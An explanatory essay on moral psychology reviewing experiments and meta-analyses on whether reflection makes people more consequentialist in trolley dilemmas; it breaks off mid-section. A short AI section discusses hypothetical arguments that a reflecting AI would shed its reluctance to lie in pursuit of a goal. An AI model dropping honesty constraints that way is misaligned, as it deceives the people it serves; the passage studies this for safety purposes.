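# Evidence on whether reflection and cognitive effort make people more consequentialist

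## What the claim says and the ideas it needs

Moral psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about how reflection affects people's moral judgments. One influential answer is that careful thought pushes people towards consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, while moral rules such as "never kill an innocent person" seem compelling because of quick intuition. Philosophers care because this might give them a reason to trust one kind of moral judgment over another. Some people who work on artificial intelligence also want to know what a machine would do with its own rules once it began to examine them.

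### Two trolley cases

Utilitarianism is the version of consequentialism that counts everyone's well-being equally. The main rival to consequentialism is deontology, the view that duties or rights require some acts and forbid others, even when doing otherwise would lead to a better outcome. Deontologists take outcomes into account but think other things ultimately matter too. Virtue ethicists instead start from character and ask what a good person would do.

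Philosophers often test these theories with sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which harming one person would save several others. In the most famous one, which Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* credits to Philippa Foot, the driver of a trolley with failed brakes can run down five workmen on the track ahead or steer onto a spur and kill one. Psychologists mostly use two variants of that story. In Switch, a bystander can save the five by hitting a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the bystander is next to a large stranger on a bridge over the track and can save the five only by pushing him off, so that his body stops the trolley. Most people approve of hitting the switch, and most disapprove of pushing the man.

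Both cases set five lives against one, so a simple consequentialist says yes to both. A deontologist can say yes to Switch and no to Footbridge, because pushing the man uses him as a means, whereas the person on the side track dies as a side effect, and the five would be saved even if he weren't there. Virtue ethics gives no fixed verdict, since much depends on whether a decent person could bring himself to push. This may be why the experiments have mostly set consequentialism against deontology.

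But some cases count against the appeal to means and side effects. In Thomson's variant, the side track loops back to the main one, so a diverted trolley will still kill the five unless it hits the one person on the loop. That person is now a means, just like the man on the bridge, yet people still tend to think it acceptable to turn the trolley. Physical contact also seems to matter. Caviola and Greene (2024), in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, describe a study in which 31% of people approved of pushing the man by hand, but 59% approved of using a switch to drop him onto the track through a trap door. His body is used to stop the trolley in both cases, and hardly anyone would say, if asked, that it should matter morally whether he is pushed by hand or dropped with a switch.

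### Greene's dual-process model

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene proposed the dual-process model to explain this pattern. It builds on a distinction that psychologists also use outside ethics, between intuitive processing, which is fast and effortless, and deliberate processing, which is slow and takes effort. Many papers call these Type 1 and Type 2 processing. According to the model, intuitive processing tends to produce deontological judgments, and deliberate processing tends to produce consequentialist ones.

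On this account, the thought of shoving a man to his death in Footbridge sets off an immediate negative reaction, a kind of alarm. Greene argues in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* that this alarm evolved. Hand-to-hand violence is far older than abstract reasoning, and an aversion to it would have benefited creatures who could hurt one another but needed to cooperate. Killing someone with a railway switch is too recent to have shaped such a response, so Switch sets off a weak alarm or none at all. In both cases a person can also weigh the costs and benefits, one death against five. In Switch that calculation meets little resistance. In Footbridge it has to override the alarm, which takes effort, and in most people it fails to. Those who approve of pushing would then be the people whose cost-benefit reasoning prevailed.

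Greene uses another pair of cases to show when the override should happen. In one, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry, and its parent can either smother it or let the soldiers find and kill everyone. In the other, a teenage girl considers killing her unwanted newborn. Both involve killing one's own child, so both should set off the alarm. But the villagers' baby will die whatever the parent does, so the consequences strongly favor smothering it, and people answer slowly and disagree. Greene's participants quickly and unanimously said no in the teenager's case. He thinks the consequentialist answer also involves feeling, but suspects that this feeling works more like a currency, something a person can weigh against other things.

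Caviola and Greene now explain the contrast in terms of learning. People attach a bad feeling directly to the act of pushing because pushing has usually ended badly, and they then have that feeling whether or not it fits the case. Cost-benefit reasoning depends on a mental model of what each action would cause in the case at hand. The two conflict in Footbridge because pushing normally does harm but in this case would minimise it.

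The first support for the model came from brain scans. Dilemmas like Footbridge produced more activity in regions that neuroscientists associate with emotion, and dilemmas like Switch produced more in regions they associate with reasoning and control. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who often reason normally but lack the usual emotional reactions, give more pro-sacrifice answers (approval of the harm that saves more people) to cases like Footbridge. The patient results are evidence about emotion more than about effort, since a patient who lacks the emotional reaction may approve of pushing without thinking harder than anyone else.

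Greene and his colleagues initially reported that people who approved of harms like the one in Footbridge took longer to answer, which suggested that they were making an effort to override another response. But McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and overturned that interpretation. Greene (2009) accepted this in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*. Greene (2023) went further in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, conceding that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still holds, chiefly because of the brain-injury studies, that distinct processes produce an emotional response and a rational one, and that these conflict. This theory is weaker than the original and no longer obviously implies that more time should change anyone's mind.

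The original model claims that "no" answers come from intuition and "yes" answers from deliberation. *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* largely grants the first claim but disputes the second. The question about reflection depends on the second claim. If "save the five" can also come to mind as a quick intuition, slowing down need not favour it, and experiments that give people more or less chance to think have produced mixed results.

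Greene also thinks that deontological philosophy is largely an effort to justify reactions people would have had anyway. Sunstein (2013), in *Is Deontology A Heuristic?*, considers the milder view that deontological thinking is a mental shortcut that generally works well but sometimes fails. Neither conclusion follows from the psychology alone, because each also requires a judgment about which features of an act ought to matter. Caviola and Greene say that science cannot show utilitarianism to be correct.

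### What "reflection" and "more consequentialist" can mean

A person who spends ten more seconds on the Footbridge dilemma has reflected, in a minimal sense. Psychologists can produce this kind of reflection by telling people to take their time, or hinder it by making them hurry.

People differ in how habitually they check their intuitions, and these differences exist long before they take part in an experiment. Researchers usually measure this habit with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of problems whose tempting first answer is wrong. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

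Another kind of reflection is studying arguments for years, as philosophers do. Someone who has worked through the loop case and the replies to it has met considerations that she would not have found by thinking about Footbridge alone. She may also answer Footbridge in a second because she already thought it through in graduate school, so her response time would make her look unreflective.

"More consequentialist" is equally ambiguous. Most experiments record whether a person approves of a particular sacrifice. Greene acknowledges that he uses the term loosely. He calls a judgment consequentialist if it is easy to justify in consequentialist terms, whoever makes it and for whatever reason. Thomson, for example, was not a consequentialist but thought it permissible to turn the trolley. Conversely, many convinced consequentialists would refuse to cut up an unwilling donor to save five transplant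 patients, though they would need to explain how refusing fits their theory.

Caring impartially about everyone differs from approving of a sacrifice, and is more demanding. The philosopher Peter Singer asks why people feel bound to ruin their clothes saving a child from a shallow pond, but feel free to buy luxuries when the same money could save a child far away. Few people live as if the two children counted equally, and few give a kidney to a stranger. Someone who does neither might still approve of pushing a man off a bridge to save five people, simply because killing doesn't bother him much. Psychologists dispute how often such approval reflects any concern for the five.

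Accepting the theory, by contrast, means holding a belief about what makes acts right, and that belief may have little effect on which rules a person keeps. Caviola and Greene, who are sympathetic to utilitarianism, regard rules against lying and causing harm as essential safeguards in real life, where nobody has the certainty that people are given in trolley problems.

Each of the three kinds of reflection might lead to any of these three changes, so there are nine possible claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Thinking for ten seconds could make people more willing to push the man without making them more generous to strangers. A decade of studying philosophy could persuade someone to accept consequentialism but leave her just as unwilling to push him.

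### Why the question matters for AI

Writers on AI use "consequentialist" in a broader sense. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?* describes a pure consequentialist as an agent that does whatever it thinks will cause the outcome it wants, whether or not that outcome is good for anybody.

Suppose a developer trains an AI to care about curing a disease and to dislike deceiving people, and a lie would sometimes speed up the cure. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes what he calls the Internal Competition Argument, which says that as an AI with such mixed motives reflects, its preferences about outcomes will squash the rest. He offers this as a reconstruction of how more pessimistic colleagues think. One way to fill in the argument is that wanting the cure gives the AI a reason to remove any obstacle, including its own reluctance to lie,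 while the reluctance gives it no comparable reason to want the cure less. Repeated reflection would then eventually remove the reluctance. But the AI would have a reason to keep it if it also cared about remaining honest, so the argument needs some reason to think that the AI wouldn't care about this, or that caring wouldn't be enough.

Human reflection serves as a precedent for how AIs' values might change. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of something simpler and broader, and offers utilitarianism as the clearest human example. Utilitarians start from much the same intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Ngo warns against relying too heavily on the comparison, because AIs may systematise their values much less than people do. People seem unusually keen to systematise their morality,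 though hardly anyone feels the urge to do the same with their taste in food.

Reflection might also lead people to keep a moral rule but change their reason for keeping it. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, written in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argues that humans should follow strict moral prohibitions because power corrupts them and warps their reasoning about the greater good. He argues that a well-designed AI would lack that flaw, so it need not refuse to push the man off the bridge. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the rule for humans, but because of its results.

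Some hopes for safe AI depend on whether reflection makes agents more consequentialist. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers don't have to build systems with long-term consequentialist goals that would be safe even if pursued to the extreme. If safety depends instead on other motives, such as a refusal to do certain things, those motives have to survive reflection. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, explains that rules are attractive because many deontological theories contain strong principles against causing harm, while standard consequentialism recommends a dangerous act whenever its expected benefits are large enough. He also argues that an AI governed by standard deontology need not be especially safe, so a rule that survives reflection would not guarantee safety.

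### Reading the statistics

Suppose people rate how acceptable it is to push the man, on a scale from 1 to 7. A group told to think carefully averages 4.3, a group told to answer fast averages 4.0, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around the average, is 1.5. The standardised difference, written *g*, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which here is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. (The full formula includes a small correction for small samples.) Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If *g* is 0.2 and the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen careful thinker would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen fast answerer about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

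For yes-or-no answers, researchers often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of a yes in one condition divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the trap-door study, 59% approved and 41% did not, so the odds of approval were 59/41, or about 1.44. For pushing by hand, the odds were 31/69, or about 0.45. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.2, although approval was slightly less than twice as likely (59% compared with 31%).

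A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Greene cites a study of harmful corporate conduct in which the average outrage a case provoked and the average punishment people wanted for it correlated at 0.98. Individual responses vary much more than averages do. If CRT scores and approval of pushing correlated at 0.2, they would share only 4% of their variation (0.2 squared), and the correlation would not show whether either one caused the other.

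Every such figure is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If the rating experiment had 100 people in each group, the interval around its *g* of 0.2 would run from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or close to medium. With 1,000 people in each group, it would run from about 0.11 to 0.29.

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often than studies with dull ones. Suppose forty laboratories test an effect that doesn't exist. By the usual standard of statistical significance, about two of them will find an effect by chance, one of them in the expected direction. If only that laboratory publishes, the literature will consist of one positive study. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into a single estimate, but it can include only the studies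 its author finds, so a careful author checks for signs that others are missing.

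## Experiments that make people think more or less

Deliberate processing is slow by definition, so if it produces pro-sacrifice answers, people should take longer to approve of a sacrifice than to refuse it. Researchers first tested this by timing people's answers, which is easy to do with a computer. They later tried to control how much people think, which is harder but can show more about cause and effect.

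### Response times

Greene's early finding was that people were slower to approve of harms like the one in Footbridge than to reject them, but this pattern disappeared when a reanalysis left out a handful of dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants approved of the harm. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, attribute the original result to those dilemmas. Presumably almost everyone rejected the harm at once in those cases, which would have made rejections in general look quick.

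Answers tend to come quickly when most people agree, whether they approve or disapprove. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, timed students on twenty dilemmas. Only 5% approved of killing one patient so that his organs could save others, and the average answer took 2.8 seconds. In a trolley case like Switch, 80% approved, and the average was 4.2 seconds. The students split 41% to 59% on a dilemma based on *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother can save one of her children only by giving up the other, and they took an average of 7.1 seconds to answer.

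Jonathan Baron and his colleagues proposed that the rarer answer takes longer. Most people lean heavily against pushing the man, so someone who ends up approving was probably closer to being torn, and close decisions are slow. This would explain the delay without any special process. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) summarise the evidence for this view in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*. Approval is slower than refusal in Footbridge, but the two answers take equally long in dilemmas that divide people evenly. Greene's model implies that refusals should still be quicker in those dilemmas. Baron and Burcu Gürçay then conducted a meta-analysis of 26 experiments and found that response time does not reliably predict which answer a person gives.

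Unlike the dual-process model, their explanation also predicts that refusals will be slower than approvals in cases like Switch, where people usually approve. Moore and colleagues found this pattern in a study that Quinlan and Cohen describe, where the slowest answers came from people who refused to act in dilemmas without bodily force.

### How researchers change the amount of thought

Response times show only which answers go with longer thinking. To find out whether thinking changes answers, researchers have to vary how much people think, and they have mostly done so in four ways.

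In cognitive load experiments, participants judge a dilemma while another task takes up their attention. In a common version, they memorise a pattern of five dots scattered over a four-by-four grid, judge the dilemma, and then pick out the pattern from four similar grids. A comparison group memorises dots in a straight line, which is easy. If the load starts too early, participants may not understand the story and will answer at random. If it starts after they have read everything, they may already have made up their minds. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, therefore showed the dots halfway through each story, after the background but before the choice. They also excluded people who remembered the dots badly (70 of the 261 participants in their first study), since those people might have ignored the dots and given the dilemma their full attention.

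A simpler method is to control how long people have to respond. A deadline gives them less time to deliberate and a compulsory delay gives them more, but someone who decides after five seconds may just wait out the rest of the delay. A tight deadline interferes with reading as well as thinking, while a generous one may not interfere with either.

Depletion studies tire people or put them under stress before testing them, on the theory that this makes them deliberate less. Experimenters have kept participants awake for long periods or had them pedal hard on an exercise bike. But psychologists dispute whether mental effort depletes people in this way. Stress also changes people's emotions, not just their capacity to think, so it is hard to tell which change caused any effect.

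The last method is to tell some participants to think carefully and others to go with their gut, or to give people the CRT first in the hope that its tempting wrong answers will make them more careful. But instructions reveal what the experimenter is interested in. A participant told to think "carefully and logically" may well guess that the experimenter wants the answer that involves arithmetic.

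### What the experiments found

Greene and his colleagues published the best-known cognitive load experiment in 2008, with 82 participants. Each dilemma appeared letter by letter above a moving stream of digits, and participants under load had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. If approving of a sacrifice takes effort, load should make approval slower, less common or both. Load slowed approvals by about three-quarters of a second, but it did not slow refusals or make approval less common.

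The slowing fits the idea that approval takes effort. It is much weaker evidence that reflection makes people more consequentialist, because participants under cognitive load reached the same conclusions as everyone else. The load may have been too light to stop people deliberating and only slowed them down, but then the experiment does not show what they would say if they could not deliberate.

Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig did find a change in the answers themselves. In 2011 they reported two experiments, one that put participants under time pressure (67 participants) and one that told them either to answer quickly or to deliberate (80 participants). Those who had to be quick gave fewer pro-sacrifice answers, but only when the dilemma involved using bodily force to harm someone on purpose. Greene's model implies this result, because those are the cases that should trigger an automatic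 emotional response.

Cummins and Cummins raise two doubts about this result. Participants had up to 35 seconds to read each story, and Suter and Hertwig did not report the stories' lengths, so people may have spent part of their reading time deciding. Also, approving of the sacrifice always meant answering "yes", and people in a hurry might say "no" more often to any question. To address the first doubt, Cummins and Cummins scrolled the text at a fixed pace and gave the hurried group about 4.4 seconds to answer the question at the end. To address the second, they asked some participants whether it was appropriate to act and others whether it was appropriate to refuse, which made "no" the pro-sacrifice answer for the second group. Time limits reduced pro-sacrifice answers under both wordings.

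This is some of the best evidence that hurry makes people refuse, but it fits Greene's explanation less well. People answered faster when a dilemma had more of the alarming features, bodily force and intended harm, though by his explanation those dilemmas should have provoked the most conflict. In a further experiment, people who rated pleasant photographs before deciding refused more sacrifices than others did, when they should have refused fewer if bad feelings cause refusal.

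Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and the others had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave pro-sacrifice answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%. That difference could be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what the dual-process model predicts. In Footbridge, where the model's prediction should hold most clearly, 25% of the hurried group and 15% of the delayed group thought it right to push. In a dilemma about throwing a dying man out of an overloaded lifeboat, approval was higher after a delay (51%) than under time pressure (46%).

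They also ran a cognitive load experiment with 311 Swedish students. Those under load approved 46.0% of sacrifices and the others 50.7%, which again was not a significant difference. Neither time nor load affected how often people gave money to charity when they could have kept it, so there was no sign that reflection made them more generous.

To show that their 35-second deadline made people more intuitive, Tinghög and colleagues used a puzzle about two bowls of jelly beans. In the large bowl, 9 of the 100 beans are winners, and in the small bowl, 1 of the 10 is. The small bowl is the better bet, but the large one is tempting because it holds more winners. The large bowl was chosen by 33.8% of the hurried participants and 18.3% of the delayed ones. But the puzzle was given in a separate session with a 7-second limit, so the result does not show that 35 seconds is short enough to make people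 intuitive about Footbridge. Many people can read a short paragraph and think about it in that time.

Still, a deadline that had no effect could not explain why approval of pushing in Footbridge rose from 15% to 25%. Carelessness might, because someone who answers at random says "yes" half the time, which raises a low approval rate and lowers a high one. It would also explain why approval fell from 80% to 69% in the one dilemma where load made a significant difference, in which a watchman can divert poisonous fumes from three patients to one. But it would not explain Switch, where approval rose from 59% after a delay to 66% under time pressure.

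Cognitive load has even made people more willing to sacrifice some people to save more. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025) gave Chinese students dilemmas in which they had to act to save the larger group. Students under heavy load chose the sacrifice 71% of the time, compared with 57% under light load. Load made no difference when someone else was about to carry out the sacrifice and the student only had to let it happen. The researchers suggest that people with attention to spare think about their own responsibility for causing a death, and that load prevents this. The analysis included only 97 students, and a gap that large would turn up by chance about 3.5% of the time if load had no effect. But the explanation is plausible, and it would mean that thinking carefully can make people more likely to refuse the sacrifice.

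*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports another instruction experiment that supports this. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2025) in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, did not change their sensitivity to consequences.

### Whether "save the five" can be an intuition

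If Greene's original model is right, few people should approve of a sacrifice before they have had time to deliberate. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this prediction in a study published in 2019. Each participant gave the first answer that came to mind, under a deadline and while memorising a pattern of dots. They then considered the same dilemma again without the deadline or the memory task, and gave a second answer. With this two-response design, researchers can see which participants change their minds, which they can't learn from comparing the averages of two groups.

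Most people did not change their minds. By Quinlan and Cohen's figures, about 74% of the pairs of answers were pro-sacrifice both times and about 10% were refusals both times. About 11% went from refusal to approval, the change that the dual-process model predicts. Of the pro-sacrifice answers people gave after reflection, 87.5% had also been their first answers.

These figures are consistent with a modest effect of reflection. They imply that about 5% of the pairs went from approval to refusal, less than half as many as went the other way, so approval rose from about 79% to about 85%. Some of that rise may come from people correcting mistakes, since anyone who misreads a story or hits the wrong key under pressure will tend to give the majority answer on the second try. But people also like to seem consistent, so some who changed their minds may have repeated their first answer.

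Many people approve at once, which is unsurprising because it is easy to see that five deaths are worse than one. But with approval that high, most of the dilemmas cannot have been much like Footbridge, where most people reject the sacrifice. The result shows that people can approve of a sacrifice quickly, but they may still do so less readily when the harm is more repellent.

Białek and De Neys tested whether people who refuse to kill one person to save five notice the case for doing it. They compared ordinary dilemmas with reversed ones, in which the participant could kill five people to save one, which hardly any moral theory would recommend. People who refused were less sure of their answer when refusing meant five deaths rather than one, by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. If they had refused only because killing feels wrong, without considering the numbers, they should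 have been equally sure in both versions. The difference remained under cognitive load, so noticing the consequences of refusing seems to take little effort. Fewer than fifty people gave the relevant answers in the first study, but a second study found almost the same difference.

Mouse movements provide similar evidence. In an experiment by Koop that Białek and De Neys describe, participants moved a cursor from the centre of the screen to one of two answers in the upper corners. Their paths curved more toward the other answer in real dilemmas than in control problems, as if they were drawn to it too. This was equally true of people who refused and people who approved.

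Białek and De Neys found that cognitive load made people less willing to sacrifice when they were asked "Would you pull the lever?" In the second study, which asked whether pulling the lever was morally acceptable, load had no such effect. Load may therefore change what people can see themselves doing more than what they think is right.

Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon varied the number of lives at stake. Cognitive load reduced approval of killing one person to save five, but not of killing one to save five hundred. They concluded that a large enough benefit makes the pro-sacrifice answer easy. Quinlan and Cohen report another reading of the same data, in which the number of lives made a difference only when people were under load or short of time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if caring about outcomes required deliberation, because numbers should then matter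 least to people who cannot deliberate.

De Neys and his co-authors defend a hybrid model, in which a dilemma can trigger consequentialist and deontological intuitions at once, and the stronger one determines the first answer. Deliberation is more likely to change that answer when the two are close in strength. Gürçay and Baron hold that both responses are available and in conflict from the start, and that the outcome depends on the person and the dilemma. On either view, reflection doesn't inherently favour one kind of answer. It might lead people to save the five in one case and spare the man on the bridge in another, which would help explain why the experiments disagree.

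### Two large meta-analyses

A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. The studies used cognitive load, depletion, time limits or prompts to think or not to think. The analysis counted only judgments about what is right or acceptable, which excluded the question about pulling the lever oneself. A positive *g* means that more thought went with more pro-sacrifice answers. The pooled *g* was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 and a *p* value of 0.057. The *p* value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if there were no effect, and this one was slightly above the conventional cutoff for significance of 0.05.

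The studies' results varied much more than chance would explain. A standard measure of this variation was 433, but it would have been about 108 if the true effect had been the same in every study. The average is therefore compatible with real effects in some settings and no effect, or the opposite effect, in others.

There were also signs of publication bias. Small studies' results vary widely by chance, so a complete collection should include some well above the average and some well below it. The published literature contained almost no small studies with results against the dual-process model. A correction called trim-and-fill adds hypothetical studies to the side with fewer until the two sides are symmetrical. After it added 17, the estimate was −0.02. Another method, PET-PEESE, uses the relation between the studies' results and their precision to estimate what a perfectly precise study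 would find. It gave −0.11, which taken literally would mean that thinking makes people less willing to sacrifice. However, PET-PEESE tends to over-correct, and the author takes the result to suggest no effect at all. Both corrections assume that small studies look different because those with unfavourable results are missing. If small laboratory studies instead interfered with people's thinking more effectively, the corrections would remove part of a real effect.

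The author then looked for conditions under which the model did better. Depletion produced larger effects than load or instructions, but none of the four methods had a significant effect alone. Studies that combined methods, such as a deadline with an instruction to think fast, should be the most powerful, but their effect was −0.09, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.00. The effect was 0.15 in both European samples and student samples. Nobody had predicted either result, and the two may partly overlap, since many of the European studies used students. In the dilemmas most like Footbridge, where someone directly injures a victim and people disagree about whether to do it, the effect was only 0.05. A subset of studies that measured concern for outcomes separately from rejection of harm also showed no significant effect.

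Alina Fahrenwaldt and her colleagues searched more widely for *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), pooling 731 effects from 139 published and unpublished studies. They found an odds ratio of 1.18 in favour of the dual-process view, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.26, an effect they describe as small but significant.

The two meta-analyses' estimates are close when put on the same scale, although their findings sound different. Multiplying *g* by π/√3 (about 1.81) and taking the exponential converts it to an odds ratio, assuming that people say "yes" whenever their inner approval passes some threshold and that approval follows a roughly bell-shaped curve. For the 2024 estimate, 0.06 × 1.81 is about 0.11, which gives an odds ratio of 1.11. If half of the people who think less approve of a sacrifice, this odds ratio means that 1.11/2.11, or about 53%, of those who think more would approve.

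| Estimate | As *g* | As an odds ratio | Approval, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 meta-analysis | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.12) | 1.11 (1.00 to 1.24) | 53% (50% to 55%) |
| The same, after trim-and-fill | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) | 0.96 (0.85 to 1.09) | 49% (46% to 52%) |
| The same, after PET-PEESE | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02) | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.96) | 45% (41% to 49%) |
| *Intuitive deontology?* | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 1.18 (1.10 to 1.26) | 54% (52% to 56%) |

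The uncorrected estimates differ by about one percentage point. Only the 2025 estimate is significant, mainly because it draws on a larger collection and is therefore more precise. The 2024 estimate is 0.06, and its interval extends about 0.06 on either side, so it reaches zero. The 2025 estimate is 0.09, and its interval extends only about 0.04 on either side, so it excludes zero. The difference in significance is therefore not evidence that the two research teams' results disagree.

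The effect is tiny, even if it is statistically significant. If 100 people were evenly split after judging in a hurry, careful thought would lead about three or four more of them to approve of the consequentialist option. That is far too small a shift to suggest that reflection turns people into consequentialists, but these experiments give people only seconds or minutes to think, so they can't show what years of thought would do.

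Publication bias could also account for most of the effect. A trim-and-fill correction lowered the estimate in the smaller collection by 0.08. If bias inflated the larger collection's estimate by the same amount, an effect equivalent to 0.09 would fall to about 0.01. Fahrenwaldt and her colleagues looked for unpublished work, which should have reduced the bias, so their uncorrected figure may deserve somewhat more trust. A small effect in the direction the model predicts seems slightly more likely than no effect.

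In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2019) reviews experiments on cooperation, honesty and moral dilemmas. He also concludes that intuition makes people avoid harming others, especially when they risk being harmed themselves, and he connects this to an instinct for self-preservation. If he is right, people who quickly refuse to push the man may be motivated less by respect for his rights than by fear of what might happen to them if they pushed him.

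### Weak experiments or a weak theory

Defenders of the dual-process model can reply that the experiments barely changed how people think. The 2024 meta-analysis gives this reply some support. Studies that checked their manipulation and found it had worked showed an effect of 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21, but they did not differ significantly from the other studies. Their most common check, comparing response times, was also weak, because it can show that people slowed down when they had to but not that they spent the time thinking.

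The reply also undermines the evidence for the model. If the manipulations don't work, the experiments that seemed to favour the model, such as Suter and Hertwig's, are as uninformative as those that didn't, such as the ones by Tinghög and colleagues.

A better objection is that the samples may have been too small. Low statistical power could explain the lack of an effect even in the experiments by Tinghög and colleagues, although Quinlan and Cohen write that the samples were too large for that. With about 550 people in each group, the time-pressure experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, but it would have needed nearly 2,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Most studies in this literature had a couple of hundred participants altogether. If the true effect is as small as the meta-analyses suggest, nearly all of these experiments were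 too small to detect it reliably, and many of those that did report an effect must have overestimated it.

Another reply is that the experiments used the wrong dilemmas. Greene recommended using only those that involve direct bodily harm and that divide people, but the prediction still fails under this restriction, as the pooled figure of 0.05 shows. A broader objection is that sacrificial dilemmas may not measure consequentialist judgment at all. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel gave a widely used set to five professional philosophers, who judged that fewer than half of the dilemmas offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. This criticism is serious, but it does not help the model, because the brain scans and much of the other evidence for the model came from the same kind of dilemma.

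Quinlan and Cohen, whose critique appeared in December 2025, object to how researchers interpret the answers. To infer that someone who approves has reasoned about consequences, and that someone who refuses has not, researchers must assume that people use only those two kinds of reasoning, that a given kind always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes in carrying out either. If half the participants approve of diverting the trolley, researchers usually conclude that half reasoned one way and half the other. But the participants might all have been guessing, or they might all have been trying to minimise deaths and made mistakes half the time, or some might have asked what a decent person would do.

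Critics are right that an answer alone does not reveal the reasoning behind it, but this matters less when the question is whether thinking changes answers. An experimenter who randomly assigns people to think more or less can measure the change in approval without a theory of what approval means. But she cannot conclude that a rise in approval is a rise in consequentialist reasoning, because cognitive load may only have made people more careless.

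Quinlan and Cohen also object that nobody has said exactly how the two processes compete. If the faster one wins, an emotional reaction should settle the judgment before calculation begins, so no conflict would slow anyone down. If the mind waits for both, refusals should be slow too. They argue that a theory this vague can accommodate almost any result, and ask its supporters to name a pattern of data that would refute it. The challenge is fair, although the theory's claim that sacrificial dilemmas set a fast process against a slow one was specific enough to be wrong, and Greene has given it up.

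Quinlan and Cohen's alternative is psychological value theory, which Cohen helped to develop. It holds that people faced with a dilemma compare how much they value each group and gradually gather evidence until one option is far enough ahead. When the values are similar, decisions are slow and inconsistent, which fits the finding that evenly balanced dilemmas take longest. The theory explains the reluctance to push the man as a bias towards doing nothing, and Quinlan and Cohen write that it accounts for more than 90% of the variation in experimental data.

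A supporter of Greene could answer that a bias against pushing is the same thing as the alarm. The two may also lead to much the same prediction. In models of this type, a bias in the starting point affects quick decisions most and matters less as evidence accumulates. If the bias against pushing works like that, people who take longer over Footbridge should be more willing to push. In the experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, however, the people who had to wait were less willing.

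## Measuring concern for outcomes and respect for rules separately

Thinking more barely changes how often people approve of a sacrifice, but it could still change why they approve. If careful thought made people care more about saving the five and also more reluctant to kill the one, the two effects would offset each other, and the approval rate might not change. This is possible under Greene's model because the two processes in it are independent, as Patil et al. (2021) note. To find out whether it happens, psychologists have to measure the two motives separately, which they can't do with an ordinary sacrificial dilemma.

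### Why one answer is ambiguous

Someone who would push the man in Footbridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track, may care no more than anyone else but not mind killing, or may prefer doing something to doing nothing in an emergency. A refusal is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from respect for the man's rights, indifference to the five, or a general reluctance to get involved.

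In *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?*, Conway compares answering a moral dilemma to choosing between a house and an apartment. One person might love both and another might like neither, but each has to pick one, and the choice doesn't show how much they liked either option.

Researchers can test whether an answer reflects concern for outcomes or respect for rules by changing the dilemma and seeing whether the answer changes. In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who would divert the trolley whether doing so saved five lives or only one. Calling that answer utilitarian would be odd, since it doesn't depend on the number of lives saved. Similarly, someone who refuses to act both when the act would kill and when it would rescue may have no particular objection to killing.

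### Process dissociation

Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method called process dissociation, which Larry Jacoby had devised for research on memory. Participants judge ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming someone improves the outcome, and matching dilemmas in which it does not. In a matching version of Footbridge, for example, the trolley might threaten only to bruise someone. Researchers then calculate two quantities from how often a person rejects the harm in each kind of dilemma:

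U = P(reject harm | harm does not improve the outcome) − P(reject harm | harm improves the outcome)

D = P(reject harm | harm improves the outcome) / (1 − U)

U stands for sensitivity to outcomes and D for rejection of harm. The equations assume that, with probability U, a person bases her answer on the outcome and accepts harm only if it does some good. Otherwise she ignores the outcome, rejecting the harm with probability D and accepting it with probability 1 − D. She therefore rejects beneficial harm with probability (1 − U) × D and pointless harm with probability U + (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives U, and dividing the first by 1 − U gives D.

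Three imaginary people show what the method adds.

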